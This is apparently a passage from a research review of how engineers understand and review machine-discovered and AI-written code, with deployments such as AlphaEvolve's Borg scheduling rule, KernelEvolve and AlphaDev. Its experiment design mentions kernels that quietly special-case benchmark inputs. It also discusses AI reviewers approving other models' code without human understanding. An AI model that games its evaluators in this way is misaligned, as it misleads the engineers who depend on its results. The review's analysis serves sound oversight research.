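| Code | Faults found | Average time spent | Markings that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Written with a model | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Oertel and colleagues estimate that participants needed 22% less time per fault in code they had written alone than in code they had written with the model. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of about 1% to 38%. The model saved participants about ten minutes of programming, while they lost only half a minute when looking for faults. But each task was a single method, and several participants expected the gap in understanding to grow with program size.

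A reviewer of machine-discovered code is in much the same position as these participants reading the unseen method. The participants missed a third of its faults even though it was short, they had a description of what it should do, and they knew it contained faults. In practice, reviewers don't know whether the code has faults, which probably makes them less alert. But they can run tests and take longer than four minutes.

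Oertel and colleagues describe other experiments on AI assistance, which give mixed results. Shen and Tamkin studied 52 developers who were learning an unfamiliar Python library, and those with AI help scored lower on a quiz afterwards. Balepur and colleagues had 54 students build a website, and those who used a coding agent could recall and explain less of their own code than those who used a chatbot. But Alakmeh and colleagues studied 21 people and found no major difference in understanding between working with and without AI. Qiao and colleagues found that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, helped 15 people get more done in an existing program without improving their understanding of it.

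Part of the explanation may be how much work people leave to the model. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, participants who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. In Qiao and colleagues' study, people who checked the code often understood more. An engineer who starts a search and reads only the winning program does less of the work than someone who discusses each change with a chatbot, so we expect the engineer to understand the result less well, though no experiment here compares the two.

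### AI help during review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment in which 29 professional developers began some of their reviews with a list of problems found by a language model. With the list, they found a larger number of minor problems, but not of serious ones. They concentrated on the lines the model had flagged and searched less elsewhere. If the model misses a fault in machine-discovered code, its list could therefore make the reviewer less likely to find that fault.

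Results were better when people used a model to help write tests. In *Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (2025), participants with this help found an average of 6.5 of 38 known faults, compared with 3.7 for those without it. One person found 22, which raised the average, but the median was 5. A test can expose a fault that its author hasn't noticed in the code, which may be why AI help was more useful here than in review. Most participants still found fewer than a fifth of the faults.

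Poor explanations can do harm. In the assertion experiment, low-quality explanations reduced the odds of a correct judgement by about 42% and made programmers more confident. The comments that helped Fry and colleagues' participants came from a program that analysed the code's behaviour, so they were probably more reliable than comments written by a language model.

*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) tested two versions of an AI review assistant with developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar. The developers generally preferred the version that offered a complete review at the start, although this kind of help narrowed reviewers' attention in the experiment with 29 professionals.

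### Readability scores and short code

If a formula could measure how well people will understand a program, a search could include that measure in its score. Raymond Buse and Westley Weimer made an early attempt in 2008. They had 120 people rate short pieces of code for readability, then built a model that predicts the ratings from simple features such as line length. Its predictions matched people's judgements about 80% of the time. But the ratings only record how readable the code looks, and people can misunderstand code that they find pleasant to read.

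Fry and colleagues tested how well Buse and Weimer's score predicted correct answers. On a scale where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.157, second among the features they measured. The best predictor, at 0.178, was the ratio of variable uses to variable changes. A model that combined many features was right 73% of the time about whether an answer would be correct. Always predicting a correct answer would have been right 57% of the time, the share of questions participants answered correctly.

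The participants' own ideas about readable code were often wrong. They most often mentioned descriptive variable names, which had no predictive power in the experiment. They answered correctly only 20% of the time about one short, clearly indented function with plenty of comments, but 75% of the time about a terse extract without comments. The questions about the two were different, which may explain part of the gap.

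Simone Scalabrino and colleagues tested more broadly whether such measures predict understanding, comparing 121 code metrics with 444 evaluations by 63 developers. They found that none of the metrics captured how well people understood the code. Researchers who later reanalyzed their data argued that combinations of metrics do better. *Verifier Warnings Do Not Improve Comprehensibility Prediction* (2026) reports that adding warnings from program-checking tools didn't help.

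These results give little support to the idea that people understand code because it is short. Fry and colleagues recommend keeping evolved patches small, since the number of words and symbols in an extract had some predictive power, at 0.097. Shorter functions, which several participants thought important, had none. But all the extracts were 50 lines long, so the experiment is weak evidence about how a ten-line program compares with a thousand-line one. Iannone and colleagues' participants rarely mentioned length, giving less code as a reason in only 5 of 372 answers.

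Code can be short and still hard to understand. For example, a reader can't tell why AlphaDev's shortened sorting routine works without looking at an earlier step. Simplifying code gives a reviewer less to read, but a team has to ask the reviewer questions about the remaining code to find out whether they understand it.

### The missing experiment

None of the experiments described here tested engineers on heuristics or kernels found by a modern search. GenProg's patches are the closest to such code, but they are small changes to programs written by people, whereas a search for a scheduling rule can produce a whole program.

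An experiment could compare the winning program from a search with an equally fit program that a good engineer wrote for the same task. Without this comparison, the researchers couldn't tell whether readers struggled because a search had found the program or because all highly optimised code is hard to read. They could also include a simplified version of the winning program to measure how much simplification helps. The programs should carry no author labels.

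*A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) lists four common ways to measure understanding: asking for information about a program, asking for opinions, asking how confident people are, and having them edit the code. Confidence is a poor substitute for the others. In Fry and colleagues' experiment, its correlation with accuracy was only 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect match. The main measures should therefore be tasks with answers that the researchers can check:

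- To test whether engineers know what the code computes, show them new inputs and ask for the output. For FunSearch's packing rule, this could mean showing several partly filled bins and asking where the next item will go.
- To test whether they know why it works, propose a change, such as deleting a condition, and ask what would happen. The researchers can then make the change and compare.
- To test whether they know where it fails, ask for an input on which the rule does worse than a standard one. Running both rules on that input settles the answer.

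The experiment should also include planted fingerprints, since an engineer might answer all these questions well and still overlook special treatment of the test cases. Gallego's kernels would provide realistic examples of varying difficulty, from the obvious branch for *d* = 2 to the slightly wrong constant. Some of the kernels should be sound, with legitimate branches for common cases. Otherwise, an engineer who rejected every kernel would get a perfect score.

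Given Braz and colleagues' results, the researchers could warn only half of the participants about fingerprints. They could also let half of the participants run the code on inputs of their choice, to see how much reading adds to testing. Or they could have participants pick a program to deploy. *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019) used a similar design, in which developers received five patches that all passed the tests, but only one was correct.

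Recruiting enough participants could be difficult. If 70% of engineers would find a fingerprint in a human-written kernel and 50% in a discovered one, an experiment with one kernel per person would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few companies employ that many kernel specialists. Having each person read several kernels of both kinds, as Oertel and colleagues did with their three methods, would considerably reduce the number of people needed.

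Testing the same people again after several months would also be worthwhile, because an operator may need to diagnose a failure long after approving a program. Oertel and colleagues' participants found many of the faults in their own code because they remembered what they had written, and someone who has only reviewed a discovered program has less to remember.

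## Code review observed in companies and open projects

In many controlled experiments, researchers plant the faults, so they know how many each reviewer missed. Field studies look at ordinary reviews, in which people often know the system and can ask the author questions. But nobody knows how many faults the code contains, so these studies mostly count what reviewers find and what goes wrong later.

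### What reviewers comment on

Most of what reviewers find concerns how easy the code is to read and change. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) examined nine reviews at a company that makes engineering software and 23 by student groups. The company's reviewers made 388 findings and the students 371. About three quarters of the findings concerned problems that did not affect what the program did, such as unclear names, missing comments and badly organised code. Excluding false alarms, the share was 77% at the company and 85% among the students.

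One reason is that the developers had tested their code before the review and had presumably fixed the obvious faults. Code selected by a search has also passed its tests, so a reviewer might find a similar mix. The company's reviewers also pointed out uncalled functions and branches that never ran, so people do notice some inert code. Such findings can save money later. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment by Bandi and colleagues in which fixing errors took 36% longer in the less well-structured of two systems that did the same job.

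*Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* reports nearly the same proportions for more than 1,400 changes that developers made to reviewed code in two projects. About 75% improved maintainability and 25% affected function.

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) compared what people at Microsoft expected from review with what they got. Bacchelli and Bird watched and interviewed 17 developers and testers, sorted 570 review comments by topic, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Among both managers and programmers, 44% gave finding defects as the main reason for review. But only 78 of the comments (14%) were about defects, and most of those pointed out simple logic errors, such as a wrong condition. Five concerned security. The largest group, with 165 comments, suggested code improvements, and a third of these were about removing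 unused or unnecessary parts.

*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reports similar figures, also from Microsoft. About 15% of comments pointed to a possible defect and at least half concerned maintainability, though the paper doesn't give the total number of comments.

Their title is a stronger claim than these figures support. If a change has two faults and a reviewer finds both but also makes twelve other comments, only 14% of the comments are about defects. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an estimate by Boehm and Basili that reviews catch 60% of defects, which is compatible with both Microsoft studies. To measure the catch rate, researchers also need to know how many defects the reviewers missed.

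Czerwonka and colleagues report that programmers found 33% of review comments useful when the reviewer had never seen that part of the program before, and about 67% by the reviewer's third review of it. Familiarity may matter more for machine-discovered code. Pelleriti and colleagues' replays suggest that a team that reruns a search may get a very different program each time, and its reviewers would then lose some of what they had learned.

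### Review and later defects

In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) checked whether well-reviewed code has fewer problems after release. They studied four releases of three open-source systems: Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which process images. They divided each system into components and counted a defect whenever developers recorded a fix within six months of the release. The table gives the number of components with at least one such defect, calculated from the paper's counts.

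| Release | Components with every change reviewed | Other components |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

In ITK, the fully reviewed components were about four times as likely to have a defect as the other 93. Review is very unlikely to have caused this difference. People had reviewed 344 of ITK's 352 changes, so many of the other components had probably changed little or not at all, and unchanged code rarely gains new defects.

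McIntosh and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that adjusts for other differences between components, such as size, earlier defects and the number of occasional contributors. After these adjustments, components with a higher share of reviewed changes had significantly fewer defects in Qt 5.0.0 and VTK, but not in the other two releases. The other factors, chiefly the number of occasional contributors, accounted for the large gap in Qt 5.1.0. The model predicts at least one defect in a typical Qt 5.0.0 component if people reviewed less than 60% of its changes, and at least two if they reviewed less than 6%.

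How people reviewed the code also seems to matter. Among fully reviewed components, those in which more changes went through without discussion had more defects in all three releases with enough data. In Qt 5.0.0, the model predicts five defects in a component if at least 84% of its changes were approved by their own authors alone. The researchers rounded every prediction up to the next whole number, so the unrounded estimate may be little more than four. A later paper, *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015), reports that reviewers' expertise is also linked to quality.

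Adjusting for known differences can't remove the effects of unknown ones. For example, nine defect-prone components of Qt belonged to a subsystem that developers had started in an experimental area with lax review rules. Its defects could be due to the lack of review or to the code being new and experimental. A company could separate these causes by choosing at random which changes get a second reviewer, but none of these studies did so.

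The method also misses every defect that nobody reported. A scheduling rule that wastes 2% of a data centre's capacity on some days may never produce a bug report, so it would count as free of defects however carelessly people had reviewed it.

### Size, speed and purpose at Google

For *Modern Code Review* (2018), Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues analysed the records of 9 million changes reviewed at Google from January 2014 to July 2016, interviewed 12 employees and surveyed 44 engineers about one of their recent changes. Changes were small, with a median of 24 lines altered. Most had a single reviewer, and the median time to approval was under four hours, compared with about 24 hours at Microsoft according to Czerwonka and colleagues. Google's developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week on reviews.

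All 44 engineers agreed that review at Google was valuable, but only two said the comments on their recent change had pointed out a bug. One of the company's first employees told the researchers that Google introduced review mainly to make developers write code that others could understand. Google also wanted more than one person to know each part of the program.

By that standard, a reviewer should reject a machine-discovered program that works but that nobody can follow, or at least ask for an explanation first. An operator that approves the program for its speed is using review for a different purpose and needs other evidence that the program is safe.

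### Reviewing code without an author

Bacchelli and Bird's participants found that the hardest part of a review was understanding the reason for the change. Questions and answers about the code made up the second-largest group of comments, and reviewers talked to the author in person in 20% to 40% of cases. Programmers also said finding defects required more understanding than any other goal of review. At Google, people who didn't know what had prompted a change sometimes misunderstood it, which caused delays and frustration.

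When a search finds the code, the reviewer may have nobody to ask why it works the way it does. Suppose a scheduling rule stops sending jobs to a machine when its memory is 83% full. If an engineer wrote the rule, the reviewer can ask why the limit is 83%, and might learn that machines crashed above that level last winter. The reviewer can then check whether newer machines also crash above it. If a search found the rule, the only reason for the limit is that programs with it scored better than the alternatives.

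An engineer who writes a rule can also tell reviewers about assumptions that don't appear in the code, such as that every job will fit on one machine. In a search, larger jobs can be left out without anyone deciding to exclude them. If the evaluator contained none, they had no effect on which program the search selected.

A language model can give reasons for its changes, and these can be useful, as when Opus called its special branch in Gallego's sumcheck kernel "the benchmark case". But when a model explains a change while writing it, the evaluator has not yet run the code. If the score rises, the search keeps the change even if the explanation is wrong. A reviewer should therefore treat the explanation as a hypothesis and test it. For example, if the explanation is that a kernel runs faster because it reads memory less often, an engineer can count the reads.

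Some notes give no reason for the change. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites research finding that AI systems' messages about their changes tend to describe what changed more than why. A model's notes also can't include warnings about cases missing from its reasoning, such as the 256-bit mode of Opus's carry-less multiplication kernel.

The search record is a better substitute. If the team has saved every program with its parent and score, the reviewer can find the step that introduced the 83% limit and see how much the score rose. An engineer can also run the rule with limits of 75% and 90% and compare the results. Human authors seldom leave such a complete record, and they forget things or change jobs. The record is probably more reliable than most authors' memories of what a line contributed to the score.

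A higher score doesn't show why the change helped or whether it would help with inputs outside the evaluator. To find out, the reviewer can ask the person who wrote the evaluator, who should know where the test inputs came from, which cases are missing and how the real workload differs. A review of machine-discovered code should include the evaluator, because it contains most of the human decisions.

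The person who wrote the evaluator may not know how the winning program works. Someone normally understands human-written code before the review begins, but a reviewer of discovered code may be the first person to understand it, unless specialists have already explained it, as Romera-Paredes and colleagues did for their packing rule.

### Pull requests from coding agents

Much more field data exists on code that people asked an AI system to write. Much of it comes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and propose changes to each other's projects. A project's maintainers can discuss a proposed change, called a pull request, and merge it into the program or reject it. *VeeReview* (2026) describes AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by coding agents in 116,211 projects. These agents usually work on a task that somebody described, so reviewers can often find out what the change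 is for. The evidence therefore bears only indirectly on discovered code.

Acceptance rates for agents' pull requests vary widely. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that maintainers accepted 83.8% of pull requests made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 91.0% of those made by humans, with similar review times. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), the average acceptance rate was 83% for OpenAI's Codex and 45% for GitHub Copilot. *VeeReview* cites a study of AIDev in which maintainers rejected 46% of the fixes that agents proposed.

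Researchers who use AIDev have reached opposite conclusions about whether agents' changes are larger than human ones, whether maintainers accept them more often and whether they take more effort to review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* attributes this to differences in the agents, projects and cut-off values the researchers chose. A single acceptance rate for AI-written code is therefore of little use to an operator.

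Pull requests are often rejected for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the code. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, most rejections happened for reasons such as another developer having already made the change or the pull request being too large. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises a study in which the main causes were reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicates, and failed builds or tests. In another study it describes, maintainers closed most rejected pull requests without commenting on any line of code. When they did comment, the most common problem was that the code didn't work properly.

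Acceptance is hard to interpret too, because reviewers sometimes improve an agent's code themselves before merging it. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 717 agent pull requests by hand and concluded that the outcome alone is not enough to judge an agent's performance.

Acceptance rates also don't measure what happens after a merge. A change still counts as accepted if maintainers revert (undo) it a week later. An operator would learn more from the share of merged changes that maintainers later revert or repair. Researchers could follow agents' changes for six months, as McIntosh and colleagues did with components, and compare them with human changes of similar size in the same projects. They would still miss faults that nobody noticed, and they would have to exclude reverts for unrelated reasons, such as a cancelled feature.

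*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research showing that many of these pull requests receive no review, and that automated agents do a substantial part of the reviewing on the rest. The people involved often direct the agent instead of checking its code independently. In a separate study of 278,790 review conversations, human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. The AI-generated code may have had more problems, or reviewers may just be more willing to ask a machine for another revision.

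### Review volume and automated reviewers

Agents can produce code much faster than people can read it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that Codex alone opened more than 400,000 pull requests on GitHub within two months of its release. Anthropic's language model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to the stock market listing prospectus cited in Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). The share was over 80% in May, according to iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026), and in single digits in February 2025.

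The prospectus also puts the daily volume of code per engineer at more than 45 times the 2024 level. If an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024, a colleague could have reviewed them in half an hour at 200 lines an hour, the speed above which McIntosh and colleagues counted a review as hasty. At 45 times the volume, reviewing one engineer's daily code at that speed would take 22.5 hours. Anthropic doesn't define what counts as a contribution, and some of the code may be tests or other material that needs less attention. Even if only a tenth of it needed careful reading, that would take more than two hours a day per engineer, compared with the 3.2 hours a week that Google's developers spent on reviews.

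Companies can respond by automating more of the review. Google already had 110 analysis programs connected to its review tool when Sadowski and colleagues studied it. The programs check for specific problems, and developers can mark a result as "not useful". Google repairs or switches off programs that get too many such marks, which the researchers considered essential for keeping developers' trust. The marks reveal false alarms but not missed faults, so a program that overlooks most problems could still get few of them.

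Reviewers based on language models can comment on a much wider range of problems, but research cited in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that their reviews of agents' pull requests focus on style over deeper concerns. Human reviewers also comment mostly on maintainability, so this doesn't show that the models are worse at finding faults. However, people learn about a program by reviewing it, which is partly why Google introduced code review. When one model approves another's code, no engineer gains the understanding that would help them repair it.

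Machine-discovered code adds little to the amount of code that needs review, because a search through thousands of candidates usually ends with a single program. At 200 lines an hour, a person can read a 50-line scheduling rule in 15 minutes. A team has time to spend several hours on such a rule, testing the model's explanations and questioning the evaluator's author, as long as it doesn't put the rule in the same queue as thousands of lines of routine code.

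## What operators report about machine-discovered code in production

The scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found for Google's data centres is seven lines long, so a reviewer could read it in about two minutes. Google published the rule and an account of how engineers tested it, which makes the rule one of the best-documented pieces of machine-discovered code in production. For most other deployments, operators have published only a description, some of the checks they ran and a figure for the gain.

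### Google's rule for placing jobs

Borg assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if half its processors are idle, and engineers call this unusable capacity stranded. Novikov and colleagues started from the rule then in production and searched for one that would strand less capacity.

For each machine, the discovered rule calculates c, the share of the machine's free CPU that the job would take, and m, the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

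score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Suppose a job needs 2 CPUs and 8 GB of memory, and three machines have room for it. Borg gives the job to the machine with the highest score, although other objectives also affect the choice.

| Machine | Free CPUs | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| B | 16 | 16 GB | 0.125 | 0.5 | −4.875 |
| C | 40 | 160 GB | 0.05 | 0.05 | −2.1 |

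The terms m/c and c/m add up to 2 if the job takes equal shares of both resources, and to more than 2 otherwise. Machine B comes last because the job would take half of its free memory but only an eighth of its free CPU. After two such jobs, B would have 12 stranded CPUs and no memory left, whereas A would have used up both resources. A and C are equally well balanced, but C ranks higher because it is emptier, which makes c + m smaller.

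Balance affects the score more than emptiness does. A perfectly balanced machine scores at least −4, even if the job fills it completely, because c + m can't exceed 2. If the job takes 3.73 times as large a share of one resource as of the other, m/c + c/m is already 4, so that machine, however empty, scores lower than any perfectly balanced one.

Balance reduces stranding for obvious reasons, but why the rule prefers emptier machines is less clear. Best fit, the standard packing rule, does the opposite and fills the fullest bin first. Novikov and colleagues describe the discovered rule as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity, but they don't explain why it prefers emptier machines. A reader can therefore know exactly what the rule computes and still be unsure why part of it works.

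Reading the code also reveals misleading variable names, which tests on ordinary jobs would miss. The variables for c and m are called "cpu_residual" and "mem_residual", but they hold the shares that the job would use, not what would remain. An engineer who trusted the names would conclude that the rule prefers machines with little left over, which is the reverse of what it does.

The other problem is a possible division by zero. If a job requests no CPU, c is zero and m/c is undefined. The published excerpt is in Python, where this would stop the program with an error. The excerpt has no guard against this, though the surrounding code may handle such jobs separately, or Borg may not allow them.

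During the search, a simulator scored each candidate on historical snapshots of Google's workloads and machines. The engineers then tested the best-scoring one on recent data that the search had not used, and released it to the whole fleet. Measurements after the release agreed with the simulator. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources. According to Novikov and colleagues, it had been in production for more than a year by May 2025.

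Borg limits the harm the rule can do by using it only to rank machines that Borg has already found to be available and able to run the job. Novikov and colleagues therefore call the resulting decisions "effectively correct by construction". In the earlier example of a job-placing rule, a simplifier could delete the branch that checked for free memory, but Borg's check is outside the code that the search can change.

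A bad ranking could still waste capacity. For instance, a rule that prefers empty machines might spread small jobs so widely that no machine has room for a large one. Operators would probably see longer waiting times rather than an error message, so they would have to keep measuring the rule's performance after release.

Google also considered a neural network trained by trial and error. Novikov and colleagues report that the discovered rule performed better and that engineers could more easily interpret, debug and predict it. The second claim is very plausible, because the rule is a one-line formula. But this comparison is weaker evidence of how discovered code compares with a rule that an engineer wrote, and a reviewer would probably have commented on the misleading variable names in an ordinary review.

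### A kernel, a circuit and compiler-generated code

Google's other early deployments used different checks. One involved a matrix multiplication kernel that helps train Gemini. The kernel divides large matrices into blocks, called tiles, and a heuristic chooses the tile size for each matrix shape. AlphaEvolve changed only this heuristic, and its evaluator measured running times on TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

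The discovered heuristic made the kernel 23% faster on average than the expert-written heuristic did, and it reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. The two figures are consistent if the kernel accounts for about 5% of training time. Novikov and colleagues estimate that the search took days and replaced months of engineering work, although the announcement from the same week gives the engineering time as weeks.

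They argue that the kernel stays correct because the tile size doesn't change the mathematical operation. Keeping the operation the same protects against gross errors, but a different tile size can still change the rounding, so engineers would need to test the kernel in the complete model.

AlphaEvolve edited part of a TPU's arithmetic circuit in Verilog, a language engineers use to describe chips. It removed unnecessary bits to save space and power. Chip designers confirmed that the new version was correct, and Google included it in an upcoming TPU.

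The saving may have been smaller than this suggests. Novikov and colleagues report that the software that turns Verilog into a physical design independently found the same improvement later in the process. The finished chip might therefore have been much the same without AlphaEvolve, though designers benefit from seeing an improvement early, in a language they can read.

The hardest code to read came from XLA, a compiler for machine-learning programs. AlphaEvolve edited XLA's intermediate output for FlashAttention, a kernel used in language models. People normally look at this output only for debugging and don't edit it. The evaluator compared every change with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

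The kernel became 32% faster, and the steps before and after it 15% faster, for one configuration of one model. Novikov and colleagues don't explain how the experts covered all inputs or how long it took them. Those details would matter to an operator considering the method, since the experts' work could easily cost more than the search. The paper reports that the scheduling rule and the tiling heuristic went into production, but it doesn't report this for the kernel and the steps around it.

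### AlphaEvolve results from 2026

A year later, Novikov and colleagues reported further deployments in less detail. One was in Spanner, a Google database that stores new data in sorted files and regularly merges them. Each merge rewrites data already on disk, so the database writes more data than its users requested. The ratio of data written to data requested is called write amplification, and AlphaEvolve reduced it by 20% by improving the heuristic that controls the merging. If Spanner had been writing ten bytes for every byte requested, it would now write eight.

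In databases of this kind, merging less often usually slows reads or uses more space. The engineers may well have checked both, but the report gives only the figure for writes. An operator with a different balance of reads and writes would need the figures for read speed and space as well.

The report also mentions cache policies that took two days to find instead of months, and a circuit in Google's next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, called the circuit's design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it directly into the chip. The remark suggests that experienced designers would not have come up with the circuit. It leaves open whether they understood it afterwards, and the report doesn't describe how they verified it.

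Engineers can check that a circuit is correct without understanding why it works, by comparing its outputs with those of a trusted design. A team that later wants to modify the circuit can verify each attempted change, but without that understanding it has little to guide it towards changes that will succeed.

The logistics company FM Logistic uses AlphaEvolve's code outside a data centre. Its warehouse in Poland has more than 17,700 picking locations, and several dozen workers on electric trucks collect boxes from them. *How FM Logistic tackled the traveling salesman problem at warehouse scale* (Klimowicz and Nawalgaria, 2026) describes a search for better rules for grouping orders into tours.

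The evaluator measured average distance per item on 60 tours from just over an hour of work. It deducted points if a program overloaded a truck, missed an order, assigned the same box twice, left older orders waiting or took too long to calculate. The winning program improved routing efficiency by 10.4% over the company's existing algorithm. Klimowicz and Nawalgaria put the saving at more than 15,000 kilometres a year at full scale.

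Klimowicz and Nawalgaria explain that the old algorithm started each tour at the single location where most orders overlapped, while the new one looks for dense clusters of items. It then filters out unsuitable orders quickly and simulates distances only for the rest. If it can't fill a truck efficiently, it puts the orders back for a later tour. They describe the result as clear rules that warehouse teams can review and adjust, so someone has evidently studied the program.

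An hour of tours is a small sample for a warehouse that runs in shifts all year, and the account doesn't mention a held-out test. The penalties are also weaker than Borg's separate check, because they only make the search avoid programs that overload trucks on the 60 tours. They don't prevent overloading when a new combination of orders arrives. Unless other software rejects impossible tours, the warehouse depends on the discovered rules to avoid them.

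### KernelEvolve at Meta

Meta uses its own search system, KernelEvolve, to write kernels for the models that select advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. It needs kernels for Nvidia chips, AMD chips and its own MTIA chips, and an expert takes two to eight weeks to write a good one for a single chip. *KernelEvolve* (2026) reports that the system runs continuously in production and has reduced that time to hours.

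Some of these kernels can save a lot of time if they are correct, even if they are no faster than average. The advertising models use more than 200 operations to prepare data, and if even one of them has no kernel for a chip, Meta may have to run the preparation on separate servers. In one production model, 99% of requests finished within 61 milliseconds without the separate servers and within 97 milliseconds with them.

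The system checks each candidate in several steps:

1. It compiles and runs the kernel.
2. It compares the output with that of a reference program in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.
3. It gives the kernel a score of zero if either step fails, and otherwise a score equal to the reference program's running time divided by the kernel's.
4. It uses profiling tools to find out where the kernel spends its time, and feeds the results into later attempts.

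KernelEvolve produced correct kernels for all 250 KernelBench problems and for 160 standard PyTorch operations on each of three hardware platforms. In production, the kernels ran between about 1.2 and 17 times as fast as PyTorch's versions. The 17-fold speedup was on one of Meta's own chips, and PyTorch has probably been tuned far less for that chip than for Nvidia's.

Here "correct" means that the outputs matched the reference on the inputs tried, within some tolerance for rounding. Such tests are useful evidence, but Wang and colleagues found that kernels that had passed them could occasionally ruin a model's accuracy. Meta's coverage of 480 configurations describes how widely the system can be applied. It doesn't show that the failure rate is zero or how a kernel will behave on unusual input sizes.

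The scale of the system makes it difficult to read each kernel. Meta had more than 8,000 kernels in Triton, the language that KernelEvolve mainly uses, although people wrote many of them. The system keeps a record of each kernel's parent, score and profiling results, with notes on possible improvements. An engineer diagnosing a slow kernel can start with this record.

### The public review of AlphaDev's sorting routines

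Anyone can read the review of AlphaDev's sorting routines for the LLVM C++ library. The reviewers saw the C++ translation, not AlphaDev's machine instructions. For sorting five items, Mankowitz and colleagues translated a 43-instruction routine instead of AlphaDev's shortest, which has 42, because the longer one led to faster C++.

Marco Gelmi of DeepMind submitted the code in January 2022, more than a year before the paper appeared. In *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* (Gelmi, 2022), he stated that reinforcement learning had generated the functions, and he linked to benchmarks on three kinds of processor.

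Two days later, a reviewer suspected that the new code made unnecessary copies of the comparator, the function that determines which of two items comes first. O'Dwyer (2022) wondered why the library's test for such copies hadn't failed, but added that he had "not particularly reviewed this code. Just glanced briefly." In February, he raised the problem again, guessed that the test's data never reached the new code, and asked for extra cases that would reach it (O'Dwyer, 2022).

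A quick reading revealed both a fault in the code and a gap in the tests. The copying was in the C++ around the sorting steps, so it probably came from the people who translated the code, not from AlphaDev. Discovered code often needs a human-written wrapper like this, and a search that scores only the core can't find faults in the wrapper.

In April, Dionne (2022) accepted the patch, calling it a "no-brainer" now that the library would use the new functions only with a few comparators known to benefit. Most of his remaining comments concerned names and style in the tests. He welcomed a new check that the sorted list contains the same items as the original. Without that check, a routine that turned 1, 2, 3 into 2, 2, 3 would pass, because its output is in order.

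None of these three comments discusses why AlphaDev could leave out an instruction. Reviewers don't need an explanation for routines this small. Mankowitz and colleagues prove that a sorting routine of this kind, with a fixed number of items, is correct if it sorts every list of zeros and ones. There are only 32 such lists of five items, so a computer can test them all in an instant.

The speed gains are harder to establish than the code's correctness. Mankowitz and colleagues report gains of up to 70% for sorting five items and about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000. Their full results also include small losses, such as sorting 262,144 decimal numbers on an Intel processor, which took 1.2% longer. They attribute the gains partly to code without conditional jumps, which programmers already knew how to write, and partly to AlphaDev's new sequence of instructions, but they did not measure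 the two separately.

*Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023) presents an ordinary C++ routine for sorting three items that compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's. Excluding the time spent reading the data, AlphaDev's routine took about 6% longer with one compiler and 24% longer with another. These were single runs on a public website, so the exact figures mean little. Still, they are a reason to be careful about judging speed by instruction count, even though Mankowitz and colleagues found the two almost perfectly correlated among their own short programs.

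Once the routines were in the library, its maintainers became responsible for them. A later proposal, *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit*, reworks the library's functions for sorting small groups of items. Anyone making such a change has to keep the steps that AlphaDev's shortcut depends on, which is easier because Mankowitz and colleagues explained them.

### Compiler rules from Magellan

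Compilers contain many heuristics that engineers have refined over decades. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov et al., 2026) used AlphaEvolve to search for new ones, including a rule for inlining, which replaces a function call with a copy of the function's code. Inlining can make a program faster, but many copies make it larger.

The search started from a rule that never inlines anything, and scored each candidate rule by the size of a complete Google search program. After a day and a half, the best rule made the program 5.23% smaller than the standard LLVM rule did. The existing compiler checks whether each inlining is legal before applying the rule, so a poor decision should affect only the program's size or speed.

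The discovered rule has 143 lines, compared with 2,115 for LLVM's human-written one. Chen and colleagues read the discovered rule and explain its main idea, which is that inlining a function called in only one place shrinks the program, because it removes both the call and the separate copy of the function. LLVM's rule, by contrast, tries to save space mostly by inlining less.

They warn against concluding that short code is generally easier to maintain. The human-written rule also has to make programs fast, and nobody knows whether a discovered rule that performed all the same tasks would be as short. Some of the 2,000 extra lines may therefore perform tasks that the new rule does not.

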